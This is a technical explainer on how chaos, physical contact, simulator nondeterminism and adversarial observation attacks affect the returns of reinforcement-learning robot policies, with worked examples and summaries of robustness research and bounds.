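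For the common discount factor γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is 0.01. Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 with this discount factor, and every positive exponent they reported for the agent exceeds 0.01. With λ = 0.05, α is 0.2, so making the change ten times smaller reduces the guaranteed limit on the return difference by a factor of only 1.6.

Wang and colleagues give a non-chaotic example in which the return really is this sensitive. The next state equals the action, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The policy is u = θx with θ above 1, and each step has cost |x|. With θ = 1.05, this behaves like the weak controller between two walls. A run that starts at 0 stays there and has zero cost. With γ = 0.99, a run that starts at 0.0001 reaches the wall after 189 steps and has a total discounted cost of about 19, where the maximum is 100. Starting at 0.00001 reduces the cost only to about 12.

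When λ exceeds −ln γ, the theorem limits how rough the return can be. It doesn't prove that the return must be fractal, meaning rough at every scale, though it is often read that way. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a perfectly smooth return under any dynamics. The limit is tight if the cost keeps distinguishing the two runs as they separate. The return over a finite number of steps is differentiable whenever the dynamics, policy and rewards are, but the bound on its slope can be very large. For λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound grows roughly like exp(0.04t), which is about 10¹⁷ after 1,000 steps.

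Wang and colleagues changed the parameters of randomly initialised policies in tiny steps and plotted the return. For a simple pendulum, the curve was nearly straight. For an acrobot (a chaotic two-link pendulum) and a hopping robot, the curve became rougher as γ rose and had no visible slope at γ = 0.99. For the acrobot with γ = 0.9, they estimated α at about 0.43. These results may not hold for trained policies.

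*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) took 600 policies from training runs of TD3, SAC and PPO. It made 1,000 copies of each policy, changed each copy by one ordinary training update on different data, and ran it for 1,000 steps. A single update changes the policy slightly in many states at once, so this tests the effect of small action deviations. Policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how much the return varied after an update. For some, up to roughly a tenth of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value.

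The simulated robots that failed collected reward at almost the same rate as their successful neighbours until they suddenly made a misstep and fell or got stuck. Some of the stuck robots recovered. Rahn and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so their result doesn't establish that chaos caused the failures. A stable gait would fail in the same way if it were close to the limit of what the robot can recover from.

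How much change a policy tolerates also depends on the algorithm that trained it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* measured how far a policy's parameters could move before half of the perturbed copies could no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which search by random variation, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how the measure was defined.

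### Does chaos make an agent dangerous?

The return can be predictable even when the state is not. In the loop with θ = 4, suppose the reward at each step equals the state. We can't predict the state 20 steps ahead from a starting value known to four decimal places, but its average over a typical run of 1,000 steps is 0.5, give or take about 0.011. The total reward is therefore typically about 500, give or take about 2 per cent. This happens because the state keeps returning to the same regions with the same frequencies, and a small nudge changes the timing of these visits but has little effect on their frequency.

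Young and Pugeault (2024) also computed exponents for the sequence of rewards and found them positive on the walker and cheetah tasks. In our example the reward exponent is positive too, yet the total reward is steady, so their result is weaker evidence that small errors change the total. Their direct test, in which the walker's total reward varied considerably after a tiny nudge, is more convincing.

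Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that the distribution of returns changes more smoothly than individual runs do. Their theorem assumes that nearby states lead to nearby distributions over the next state, with a Lipschitz constant below 1/γ. They acknowledge that deterministic chaotic systems violate this assumption and suggest that noise usually restores it. But adding the same noise to every next state doesn't restore it, because the distance between the two distributions still equals the distance between the noise-free next states. The theorem therefore covers fewer noisy systems than they suggest.

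Whether a chaotic loop is safe depends on which states it visits and how close they are to states from which it can't return. If all states above 0.99 were unsafe, the loop with θ = 4 would be unsafe about 6 per cent of the time, with or without action errors. If only states below −1 were unsafe, the undisturbed loop would never reach one, but a single small error could send it there. For example, the run from 0.9 reaches 0.99994 at step 12. If the action just before is too large by 0.001, the state at step 12 is 1.0004 and the next state is negative. After that, the state at least quadruples in size at every step, and by step 19 it is below −50.

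With θ = 3.9 the loop is still chaotic, with an exponent of about 0.5, but its undisturbed state never rises above 0.975 once it has settled. Starting from 0.9, no sequence of action deviations of up to 0.04 can push the state out of the range from 0 to 1. Bounding the deviation of every action therefore keeps the state in this range permanently, even though the bound isn't enough to predict the state more than a few steps ahead.

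The evidence from trained agents is similarly mixed. Dreamer V3's pole-balancing policies were chaotic, but they kept the pole within a high-reward region and scored 979 out of 1,000. Young and Pugeault report that SAC's humanoids often fell because their dynamics were unstable. Reducing the humanoids' Lyapunov exponents by a factor of ten or more raised their returns by an average of 9 per cent, but the same treatment did not improve SAC's returns on the walker's walking and running tasks.

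Some states are valuable because small errors grow quickly there. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) computes exponents with the policy's response switched off, so that only the plant affects how the difference between two runs grows. For the toy plant, this open-loop exponent is ln 1.2 = 0.18 under either controller. Agents rewarded only for seeking states with large open-loop exponents learned to swing pendulums upright and hold them there. On four pendulum-like systems, they reached at least 98 per cent of the height of the upright pose. A high open-loop exponent marks states where the agent depends on its feedback, but only the closed-loop exponent shows whether that feedback is strong enough to keep nearby runs together.

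## Why does physical contact make small differences matter more?

In the chaotic loop with θ = 4, each step multiplied a small difference by at most 4. Physical contact has no such limit, so two almost equal states can become very different within one time step when a foot meets the ground or a gripper catches the rim of a cup.

### Smooth motion and sudden events

Engineers model contact with hybrid dynamical systems, in which smooth motion alternates with sudden events. *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) defines these systems through modes, guards and resets. A mode is a regime with its own smooth dynamics, such as a foot swinging through the air, sticking to the floor or sliding along it. A guard is the condition that ends a mode, such as the foot's height reaching zero. A reset is the sudden change in the state at that moment, such as the foot's downward velocity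 dropping to zero.

Suppose a ball flies towards a wall at 2 metres per second and bounces back at the same speed. In a second run, the ball starts 1 mm further back and hits the wall half a millisecond later. During that half millisecond the balls in the two runs move in opposite directions, so their velocities differ by 4 metres per second. If a time step ends in this interval, it has turned a position difference of 0.001 metres into a velocity difference of 4 metres per second, a factor of 4,000. With a gap of one thousandth of a millimetre, the factor would be 4 million. The factor grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every possible gap.

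This velocity difference disappears as soon as the second ball bounces, because both balls hit the wall, just at different times. The difference can last if only one ball hits the wall. For example, if one ball hits the very end of the wall and the other just misses, the first flies back and the second flies on, and a second later they are 4 metres apart.

Friction can similarly magnify small differences in action. Suppose friction holds a 1 kg block in place against forces up to 4.9 newtons but resists with only 3.9 newtons once the block slides. A steady push of 4.89 newtons leaves the block where it is, while a push of 4.91 newtons moves it about half a metre in one second. Lu, the constant that bounds how much a change in action can affect the next state, is therefore infinite too, and the geometric-sum bound gives no information about a run that passes through such a state.

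### Carrying a small error through an impact

Most impacts are less dramatic, and we can calculate what they do to a small error. The saltation matrix, Ξ, turns the difference between two runs just before an event into the difference just after it. Let δx be the difference before the event. F⁻ and F⁺ are the rates of change of the state before and after it, DR is the Jacobian of the reset, and Dg is the gradient of the guard function, which reaches zero at contact. If the guard and the reset do not depend on time, the derivation by Kong and colleagues has three steps:

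1. The disturbed run reaches the guard later than the undisturbed one by δt = −(Dg·δx)/(Dg·F⁻). A negative δt means that it arrives early.
2. During this delay the disturbed run still follows the old dynamics, so its offset grows to δx + F⁻·δt, and the reset multiplies this offset by DR.
3. Meanwhile the undisturbed run has already moved on by F⁺·δt under the new dynamics.

Subtracting the two and substituting for δt gives

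Ξ = DR + (F⁺ − DR·F⁻)·Dg / (Dg·F⁻)

The second term comes entirely from the difference in timing, so it is zero if a clock triggers the event and both runs switch at the same moment.

Suppose a ball keeps a fraction e of its speed each time it bounces off the wall. If two balls approach at the same speed, 1 mm apart, the first has moved e millimetres back from the wall by the time the second arrives. The gap is now e millimetres, and the balls have swapped order. The saltation matrix accounts for this by multiplying both the position error and the velocity error by −e, so a perfectly elastic bounce preserves the size of the error and a bounce with e = 0.5 halves it. The Jacobian of the reset alone would leave the gap at 1 mm, because the reset changes only the velocity.

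If the ball falls onto a floor, gravity adds an entry of (1 + e)·a/|v| to the matrix, where a is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the impact velocity. This entry turns a position error into a velocity error. For an elastic bounce at 2 metres per second it is 9.8 per second, so a position error of 1 mm becomes a velocity error of about 0.01 metres per second. At 0.02 metres per second it is 980 per second, and it grows without limit as the impact speed approaches zero.

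The formula breaks down in that limit because its denominator, Dg·F⁻, is the speed at which the state crosses the guard, which goes to zero. This also happens in grazing contact, where the ball barely touches a surface. The matrix is valid only if all nearby runs go through the same sequence of events, but some runs near a grazing one never touch the surface.

Simultaneous contacts break the same assumption. If a robot would otherwise land on both feet at once, the slightest tilt decides which foot touches first, and each order has its own saltation matrices. For these cases, Kong and colleagues recommend the Bouligand derivative, which combines the matrices for the different orders. The factor by which an error grows then depends on its direction, even for very small errors.

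A system with contact can still be provably stable. For a run with several impacts, we multiply the Jacobians of the smooth phases and the saltation matrices in the order they occur. Kong and colleagues cite an extension of contraction theory to hybrid systems, which shows that all runs converge if the smooth motion and every saltation matrix shrink small differences.

### A ball between round pegs

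Even a perfectly elastic bounce can multiply an error if the surface is curved. An example is a small ball bouncing back and forth between two round pegs, each with a radius of R = 0.1 m, with a gap of L = 1 m between their surfaces. Physicists call such a system a billiard, which the online textbook ChaosBook describes as simple motion interrupted by instantaneous kicks.

Suppose the ball heads straight for the centre of a peg, except for a tiny error θ in its direction. It hits the peg Lθ to one side of the intended point. There, the surface faces a direction that differs by Lθ/R, and a reflection doubles this difference. The ball therefore leaves with an angle error of

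θ + 2Lθ/R = θ·(1 + 2L/R) = 21θ

This estimate ignores the ball's sideways offset as it leaves each peg. Including it raises the factor to about 22 from the second bounce on. The table starts with an error of one millionth of a radian.

| Bounces | Angle error, 21 times per bounce | Angle error, including the sideways offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000021 | 0.000021 |
| 2 | 0.00044 | 0.00046 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.0101 |
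| 4 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

After the fourth bounce, the ball is about 0.2 m off course by the time it should hit the next peg, so it misses. Aiming a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only two or three bounces, because the Lyapunov exponent is about 3 per bounce. An agent that could steer the ball between bounces would have to remove more than 95 per cent of the angle error each time to stop it from growing.

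The same geometry describes light reflecting off a convex mirror. *A finite-time exponent for random Ehrenfest gas* (2014) uses the spherical-mirror formula to describe how a circular obstacle spreads a narrow beam of trajectories, and *Chaotic scattering from pinball machine like systems* derives the corresponding formula for hard disks. Off-centre hits spread the beam more. If the ball strikes the peg at 60 degrees from head-on, the factor is 41 instead of 21, and it becomes infinite for a grazing hit.

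How much an error grows at each bounce depends on the size and spacing of the obstacles. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers disks with a radius of 2 cm spaced 5 cm apart, which make the error grow about fivefold per bounce. An initial error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. In an example from Wolfram Science, balls fall through an array of round pegs, and small differences in direction roughly double at each bounce. At that rate, an error of one millionth of a radian would take about 18 bounces to reach 0.2 radians.

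### The same policy on two processors

Robot simulations contain many contact events, so even a rounding difference can change the outcome of a task. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks that researchers use to compare robot policies. In one test, they ran the same policy from the same starting state on two computers, with the same random seed and the same type of graphics processor. The computers differed only in their central processors, one made by AMD and the other by Intel.

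The task came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The two runs' simulated states differed slightly after step 0. Their rendered camera images first differed at step 54, and the policy's actions at step 58. At step 88, the runs differed in reward and in whether the episode was over.

Jiang and colleagues traced the growth to the contact forces on a bowl that the robot was grasping and lifting. At one point, the bowl and the table were in different contact modes in the two simulated runs. Both robots received identical commands until step 58, so physics alone had enlarged the difference until then. After that, the policy responded to different images, and its actions also increased or reduced the difference.

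The researchers repeated the comparison with other benchmarks and policies, changing either the central processor (CPU) or the graphics processor (GPU).

| Benchmark and policy | Changed part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | CPU | States differed on all 10 tasks, images and actions on 5 |
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | GPU | Actions differed from step 10, then states, images and rewards |
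| CALVIN, GR-1 | CPU | No difference in 50 pairs of runs |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | GPU | Actions differed from step 0, then states and images |
| SimplerEnv, CogACT | CPU | Actions and states differed from step 0, success labels from step 38 |
| SimplerEnv, CogACT | GPU | Actions and states differed from step 0, but both runs failed |
| RoboCasa, StarVLA | CPU | States and contacts differed immediately, success labels from step 19 |
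| RoboCasa, StarVLA | GPU | Actions, states and contacts differed from the first steps, success labels from step 18 |

Repeated runs on the same machine were bit-identical, and the CALVIN result with different CPUs shows that runs can also agree across machines. Jiang and colleagues report a detailed contact analysis for only one LIBERO task, so the table does not show that contact caused every divergence.

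People often check a simulator by recording the actions from one run and replaying them on another machine. Jiang and colleagues point out that this removes the feedback between policy and simulator. In the LIBERO example, a replay would have sent the same commands to both robots even after step 58, when the images differed, so it would have missed any growth in the difference caused by the policy's responses. A replay can also exaggerate the drift. If we replay the strong controller's recorded actions on the toy plant, each step multiplies a difference by 1.2, whereas the closed loop would halve it.

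Individual episodes can change without changing the average result. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies, success rates changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging over repeated runs is a practical way to reduce this noise. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) repeated every condition in the robot experiments in *Do My Samples Help?* because their simulator, a GPU version of MuJoCo, does not give identical results each time.

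### Softening the contact

Many simulators and planners soften contact so that the force rises smoothly as two bodies approach each other. This gives the simulated dynamics a finite Lipschitz constant. It also helps gradient-based planning. With hard contact, moving a finger that is not touching a box has no effect on the box, so the gradient does not show that the finger should move closer.

*Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that scales the contact force by 1/(1 + exp(−κd)), where d is how far one body has sunk into the other and κ sets the stiffness. This function's steepest slope is κ/4, so a contact that is six times as stiff can be six times as sensitive to a small difference in position.

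Aditya and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance at three values of contact stiffness, κ, then tested the policies in MuJoCo five times per motion. The robot fell in all 20 tests at κ = 50, in 16 at κ = 100 and in none at κ = 300. A drift bound that relies on soft contact may therefore be of little use for a robot with hard feet on a hard floor. But the gradients also varied much more at high stiffness, so to train at κ = 300, the researchers simulated ten slightly different versions of each hard contact and averaged the results.

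A planner can also use softened contact if it accounts for the error that this introduces. Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, bound the error at each step. They write the next state under hard contact as

x(t+1) = f_κ(x, u) + E_κ(x, u)·w

where f_κ is the softened model and w has one entry for each contact, always between 1 and 2. The matrix E_κ measures how strongly the contact forces depend on the amount of softening, which κ sets in their model. Here a larger κ means softer contact.

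The range of w excludes zero because the error always has the same direction. Softened contact pushes an object before the finger reaches it, so the real object always lags behind the modeled one. In an example with one finger pushing one object, a planner that relied only on the softened model failed to reach the goal under hard contact. Li and Chou's planner overshot the goal in the softened model to compensate, and the object reached the goal.

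Their method plans the trajectory together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it. It then adds up the errors from all earlier steps, after the controller's corrections, to obtain a reachable tube, a set around the planned trajectory that should contain the real one. The planner accepts only plans whose whole tube avoids collisions and respects the other limits. Li and Chou tested it on three tasks:

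- **Turning a bucket with two arms.** Over 1,000 simulated trials, none of the method's runs broke a constraint, compared with 3.1 per cent for an earlier planner that used a rule of thumb to limit its trust in the softened model. In the earlier planner's failures, the arms collided or the bucket fell off the table. The average position error was 14.5 cm against 15.2 cm, so the gain in accuracy was small. On real robot arms, the bucket stayed largely inside the tube.
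- **Moving a box with two arms.** The sharp corners of the box made the planner unstable, and the box ended up further from its goal than it had started. Smoothing the corners reduced the final error to 9 mm, but the box then left the tube, because the bound does not cover the error from smoothing the shape.
- **Turning a cube in a robot hand.** The hand has 16 joints and had to turn the cube by 90 degrees. The cube stayed inside the tube and finished within 9 mm and 2.2 degrees of the goal. Planning this one-second motion took 610 seconds.

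The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The method approximates deviations from the plan with a linear model, and the tube does not include the resulting error. The method also ignores uncertainty about mass, friction and shape, and assumes that objects move slowly enough for their momentum not to matter. The formula for the bound assumes that contacts do not affect each other, although a numerical check on the bucket task suggests that it still holds when they interact weakly.

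### When contact removes errors

Robots and people also use contact to correct errors. Someone who wants a book flush against the back of a shelf can push it until it stops, because the back of the shelf determines the final position. Kong and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which many balls start at slightly different positions and velocities and land on a slope without bouncing. Afterwards they all move along the surface, so the differences perpendicular to the slope are gone, but those along it remain. The saltation matrix predicts the loss of the perpendicular differences, as it did for the wall with e = 0.

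Whether the error grows also depends on the shape of the surface. The peg formula applies to a hollow surface if we make R negative. With L = 1 m and a hollow of radius 2 m, the factor 1 − 2L/R is zero, so the bounce removes the angle error and leaves only a sideways offset. Between two such hollows the error no longer grows, but it doesn't die out, because an elastic bounce loses no energy. In the small-angle approximation, it returns to its initial value after six bounces, whereas the round pegs would have multiplied it by more than 100 million.

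Impacts can stabilise a motion without sensors. Kong and colleagues describe work that uses saltation matrices to explain why certain paddle motions stabilise juggling and why pulling a leg back just before landing stabilises running. That work also identified terms in the matrices that engineers can adjust to make a repeated motion stable without feedback.

A closing gripper can remove a small position error but turn a slightly larger one into a failed grasp. Suppose two fingers start 8 cm apart with a 4 cm wide block between them. As the fingers close at equal speed, one touches the block first and pushes it towards the middle until the other finger touches it too. This removes any offset of up to 2 cm from the middle, but not an error along the fingers. If the offset is 2.1 cm, one finger comes down on top of the block and the grasp fails.

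## Does the size of an action change predict the damage it does?

The gripper that corrects a 2 cm offset but fails at 2.1 cm shows that damage can jump suddenly. In experiments with trained policies, larger action changes often do no more harm than smaller ones, even with the same robot and policy, so a limit on the size of each change is an unreliable guide to damage.

### Two attacks on the same policies

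In the clearest comparison, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots with PPO, then altered the policies' observations without directly altering the true state. They call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each attack could shift every normalised sensor reading by up to 0.05 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and up to 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and for Humanoid.

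One attack searches for the observation that changes the policy's action the most, relative to the policy's own randomness. Another learns an action-value function, which estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, then searches for the observation that leads to the least valuable action in the true state. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Value-guided change |
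|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, the attack that searches for the largest change in the action reduces the reward by about 3 per cent, hardly more than random noise does. The value-guided attack reduces it by 80 per cent, although in any given state the first attack changes the action at least as much if its search succeeds. On Humanoid, the two attacks do similar damage, so the size of an action change is sometimes a good guide to the damage.

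These figures come from one policy per robot, and the searches are approximate. The paper does not report how far each attack actually moved the actions, so we can't calculate the damage per unit of action change.

An attack that uses a value function can still be weak. A third attack used the state-value function that PPO learns during training and chose the observation with the lowest estimated value. It left Walker2d's reward at 4,589. An observation can have a low estimated value and still lead the policy to an action that works well in the true state.

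### Noise from ordinary training

Small deviations can do similar damage without an attacker. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied the deviations that training produces. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a network using small random batches of data, so every update is noisy and shifts the policy's actions slightly.

The researchers trained networks to imitate experts on Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Ant (a four-legged robot). They made the task as easy as possible so that a failure would be hard to blame on the data or the network. The experts and the dynamics were deterministic, and the imitating network was large enough to represent the expert exactly. Each expert supplied 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, and the researchers trained on 900 of them. At every checkpoint, they ran the policy from the same 20 starting conditions.

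On Walker2d, the reward fluctuated from one update to the next by more than half of its maximum, while the action-prediction loss on held-out expert data varied by less than 1 per cent of its range. Supplying fresh expert data at every training step did not stop these swings. Larger batches and faster learning-rate decay, which both reduce noise in the updates, made the swings smaller.

A lower loss did not guarantee a steadier policy either. The default transformer ended with a loss of 0.013, against 0.016 for the default network without attention. But during the middle half of training, the transformer averaged 84 per cent of the expert's reward, and the network without attention averaged 95 per cent. When Block and colleagues averaged the transformer's weights over recent updates, its final loss stayed at 0.013, but the range of its rewards during the middle half of training fell from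 56 to 10 per cent of the expert's reward.

The loss is an average over the expert's states, so the experiment shows only that a small average error on the expert's path predicts return poorly. It does not show the same for a strict limit on the error at each step. The effect also varied between robots. For the simpler network, the range of rewards was 37 per cent of the expert's reward on Hopper, 15 per cent on Ant and 3 per cent on Humanoid. The HalfCheetah imitators never matched their expert.

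Block and colleagues also prove, for a linear system, that the gap between imitation loss and lost return can grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose an imitator's action differs from the expert's by a function of the state that is zero at the origin and has a Lipschitz constant of at most δ. Over a horizon H, every such imitator has an imitation loss of at most order Hδ², but the worst one loses return of at least order H·(exp(cHδ) − 1), where c is a positive constant.

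Action errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose the state x is a single number that starts at 1, and the expert's loop keeps it there. One copy of the expert adds 0.05x to every action, and another subtracts 0.05x. On the expert's path, each copy's action is off by 0.05 at every step, so both have a total squared error of 0.25 over 100 steps. When the copies run on their own, the first copy's state grows to 131, while the second's shrinks to 0.006. If the penalty at each step is |x|, the total is 100 for the expert, 2,610 for the first copy and only 20 for the second.

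The second copy therefore beats the expert, even though its errors are the same size as the first copy's. Some copies in Block and colleagues' construction also beat the expert. Block and colleagues suggest that reward swings during training because the noise keeps moving the network between copies that amplify errors and copies that don't.

### The direction of the change

The two copies differ only in the direction of their errors. For small deviations in a smooth loop, the drift after T steps is approximately a weighted sum,

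x′(T) − x(T) ≈ G(0)·δ(0) + G(1)·δ(1) + … + G(T−1)·δ(T−1)

where δ(k) is the action deviation at step k. The matrix G(k) describes how the dynamics turn that deviation into a state difference and how the remaining closed-loop steps then stretch or shrink it. A limit on every action bounds the length of each δ(k), but G(k) can be large in one direction and almost zero in another.

Suppose one motor drives a coordinate with a loop factor of 1.05, as under the weak controller, and a second motor drives a coordinate with a loop factor of 0.5, as under the strong controller. After 100 steps, a constant offset of 0.01 on the first motor produces a drift of 26.1, while an offset fifty times as large on the second produces a drift of only 1.0. An attack that maximizes the action change may target only the second motor if the policy's output for that motor responds most strongly to the attack.

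Direction matters even for a single motor, because a deviation can push the same way at every step or change sign. The table shows the drift of the weak controller after 100 steps for several patterns of deviation, none larger than 0.01.

| Deviations in the weak controller's loop | Drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 at every step, always the same sign | 26.1 |
| 0.01 at every step, random signs | typically 4.1 |
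| 0.01 at every step, alternating signs | 0.64 |
| 0.01 at the first step only | 1.25 |
| 0.01 at the last step only | 0.01 |

The constant offset produces 41 times as much drift as the alternating one, although both have the same size at every step. The single deviation at the first step also produces more drift than 100 alternating deviations, because the alternating ones largely cancel.

Direction matters for sensor errors too. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot strayed slightly but still arrived when an attack spread its perturbation evenly over all sensor readings, but it ran into hazards and never reached the goal when the attack concentrated the same total perturbation on the front readings. *Robust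 Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise trains an attacker to concentrate on the most important readings.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues argue that an agent pushed away from its usual action may find another that earns almost as much, so the largest change in behaviour need not cause the largest loss. The robot example supports this, but their formal conditions for a successful attack don't. Both conditions rely on the sum of the changes in probability across all actions, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack.

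### The timing of the change

When several equal deviations occur in the toy plant, the first adds most to the final drift under the weak controller, and the last adds most under the strong one. In most tasks the loop factor changes from state to state, so the most sensitive moment may come anywhere in the run.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Pong in which the damage from a perturbation depended on when it occurred. At step 25 of one episode, when the ball was far from the agent's paddle, a perturbed image had no effect on the score. At step 84, a small perturbation changed the agent's move from up to down, and the agent missed the ball. The researchers therefore attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. In five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as attacking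 at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

A strong preference for one action is only a rough sign of a sensitive moment, because it does not measure what happens after the action changes. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attack a simulated racing car using a learned model of its dynamics. At each step, the attack tries 200 steering angles in the model and predicts how far the car would be from the middle of the road three steps later. It changes the steering only if one of these angles would move the car far enough from where it would otherwise have been.

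One wrong steering action was enough to cause a crash or loss of control in most cases. The preference-based attack had to target about 80 of the 400 steps to have the same effect. It tended to attack on straight stretches, where the policy strongly preferred one action but could easily recover from a mistake. The look-ahead attack mostly targeted the approach to corners, where the car was less stable.

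Sun and colleagues also trained an attacker that needs no model and chooses when to intervene. It needed to attack one step on Hopper, two on an inverted pendulum, three on Walker2d and five on HalfCheetah to reduce the reward significantly. The results show that timing matters, but because these attacks could force the policy to take a very different action, they don't show that a small error at the right moment would be enough.

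*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also searches for sensitive states. It calls a state critical if replacing the agent's action there with a random one sharply reduces performance, and then trains an attacker to exploit such states. This definition measures damage directly, but it can miss a state where most wrong actions are harmless and only one is disastrous.

A test for small errors should use small changes. Goyal did this by slightly changing single actions in robot manipulation tasks. An evaluator could use the same test to choose which states to perturb.

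### Measuring amplification fairly

The cleanest test compares two runs that start in the same state, use the same random draws for the environment and the policy, and differ only in the action deviations. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs the toy plant at every step under the strong controller. The state then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.115, while an action offset of 0.01 shifts it by 0.02. With separate random draws, we would need about 270 runs with the offset and 270 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If both runs use the same noise, it cancels, and a single pair differs by exactly 0.02.

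Using the same random seed does not always keep two runs' random draws matched. If one run draws an extra random number, every later draw shifts, so the evaluator should fix the draws for each step in advance. Running a pair without any deviation also helps, because any gap between those two runs comes from hardware or software differences and sets the smallest drift the test can detect. Block and colleagues partly follow this design by comparing successive policies from the same 20 starting conditions.

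The evaluator should record the drift at every step, because a single measurement may not show how fast it grows. Under the same constant offset, a loop that multiplies existing drift by 1.05 at each step drifts only about twice as far in ten steps as one that multiplies it by 0.9, but more than 30,000 times as far in 200 steps. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope estimates the Lyapunov exponent, while bounded drift levels off. If some runs end early when the robot falls, the plot should also show how many pairs of runs remain at each step, because the average drift may appear to shrink when the worst runs drop out.

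Random deviations are a useful baseline but a poor guide to the worst case. In the 2020 comparison, Humanoid scored slightly higher with random noise than without it, though the difference was well within the variation between episodes. Both searched attacks in the table cut its reward by about four fifths. Block and colleagues' Humanoid imitators, which were different policies, also performed well under training noise, but Block and colleagues didn't test them against searched deviations.

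A failed search for damaging attacks doesn't prove that a policy is safe. On Walker2d, random noise, the attack based on PPO's own value function and the largest-change attack each left the policy with at least 96 per cent of its reward, and an evaluator who had stopped there would have called it robust. Even the strongest search gives only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

To test whether size predicts damage, the evaluator also has to record the action deviations. These should be measured in the drifted states to exclude the policy's ordinary response to drift. Repeating the test with deviations of several sizes can then show whether damage rises gradually or jumps at a threshold.

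State drift, return and failure need separate measurements. A walking robot that lags half a step behind has a large drift but almost the same return, and the copy that subtracts 0.05x drifts away from the expert while earning a better return. Average returns can also hide rare failures. Under the largest-change attack, Walker2d's reward had a standard deviation of 716, compared with 38 without an attack. If 48 of the 50 episodes had gone normally and two had ended with a reward of about 900, the average would be about 4,470 and the standard deviation about 730, close to the reported figures. The 3 per cent drop in average reward may have come from a few falls, which would matter far more to someone using a real robot than a 3 per cent drop in every episode.

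## How much return can be lost when each action distribution shifts by a bounded amount?

A proof, unlike an attack experiment, can cover every allowed attack. Zhang and colleagues gave such a proof in the 2020 paper that compared attacks on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Their theorem bounds the lost return in terms of how much an attack can change the policy's action probabilities.

### An adversary that changes only the observations

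A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ. A state-adversarial MDP adds a set B(x) for every state x, containing the observations that an adversary may show the agent in place of x. For a sensor with a bounded error, B(x) holds every reading within that error of x. Each step has three parts:

1. The adversary picks an observation x̂ from B(x).
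2. The agent draws an action from π(·|x̂), the distribution it would use if x̂ were the true state.
3. The environment applies that action in the true state x.

The adversary can therefore change the true state only through the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary always shows the agent the same observation in a given state.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary chooses the observations, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. We can compute the worst loss exactly when there are few states, but for a robot with continuous states we usually have to train an adversary instead.

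Finding the best policy against the worst adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and a reward of at most 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a return of 100. If an adversary can replace the state the policy sees with any other, it can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, and the return falls to 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a return of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores the state. A policy that always takes the same action has a return of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. No policy is the best from all three starting states, so this example has no optimal policy in the usual sense.

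### The bound and its proof

Let τ be the largest total variation distance between π(·|x) and π(·|x̂), over all states x and all observations x̂ in B(x). Let Rmax be the largest absolute reward in a single step. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues states that, from any starting state and under the worst adversary,

lost return ≤ α·τ, with α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·Rmax

The proof relies on a theorem that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017 for constrained policy optimisation, a method for training policies under safety limits. That theorem compares the returns of any two policies. Here one is the undisturbed policy and the other is the same policy under attack. The loss has two parts:

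- **Different actions in the same states.** In any state, the attack changes the action probabilities by at most 2τ in total, so the expected reward changes by at most 2τ·Rmax. Over a whole discounted run, this adds up to at most 2τ·Rmax/(1 − γ).
- **Different states.** The attacked policy also reaches states that the undisturbed policy would not. The 2017 theorem limits this part of the loss to 2γτ·Rmax/(1 − γ)².

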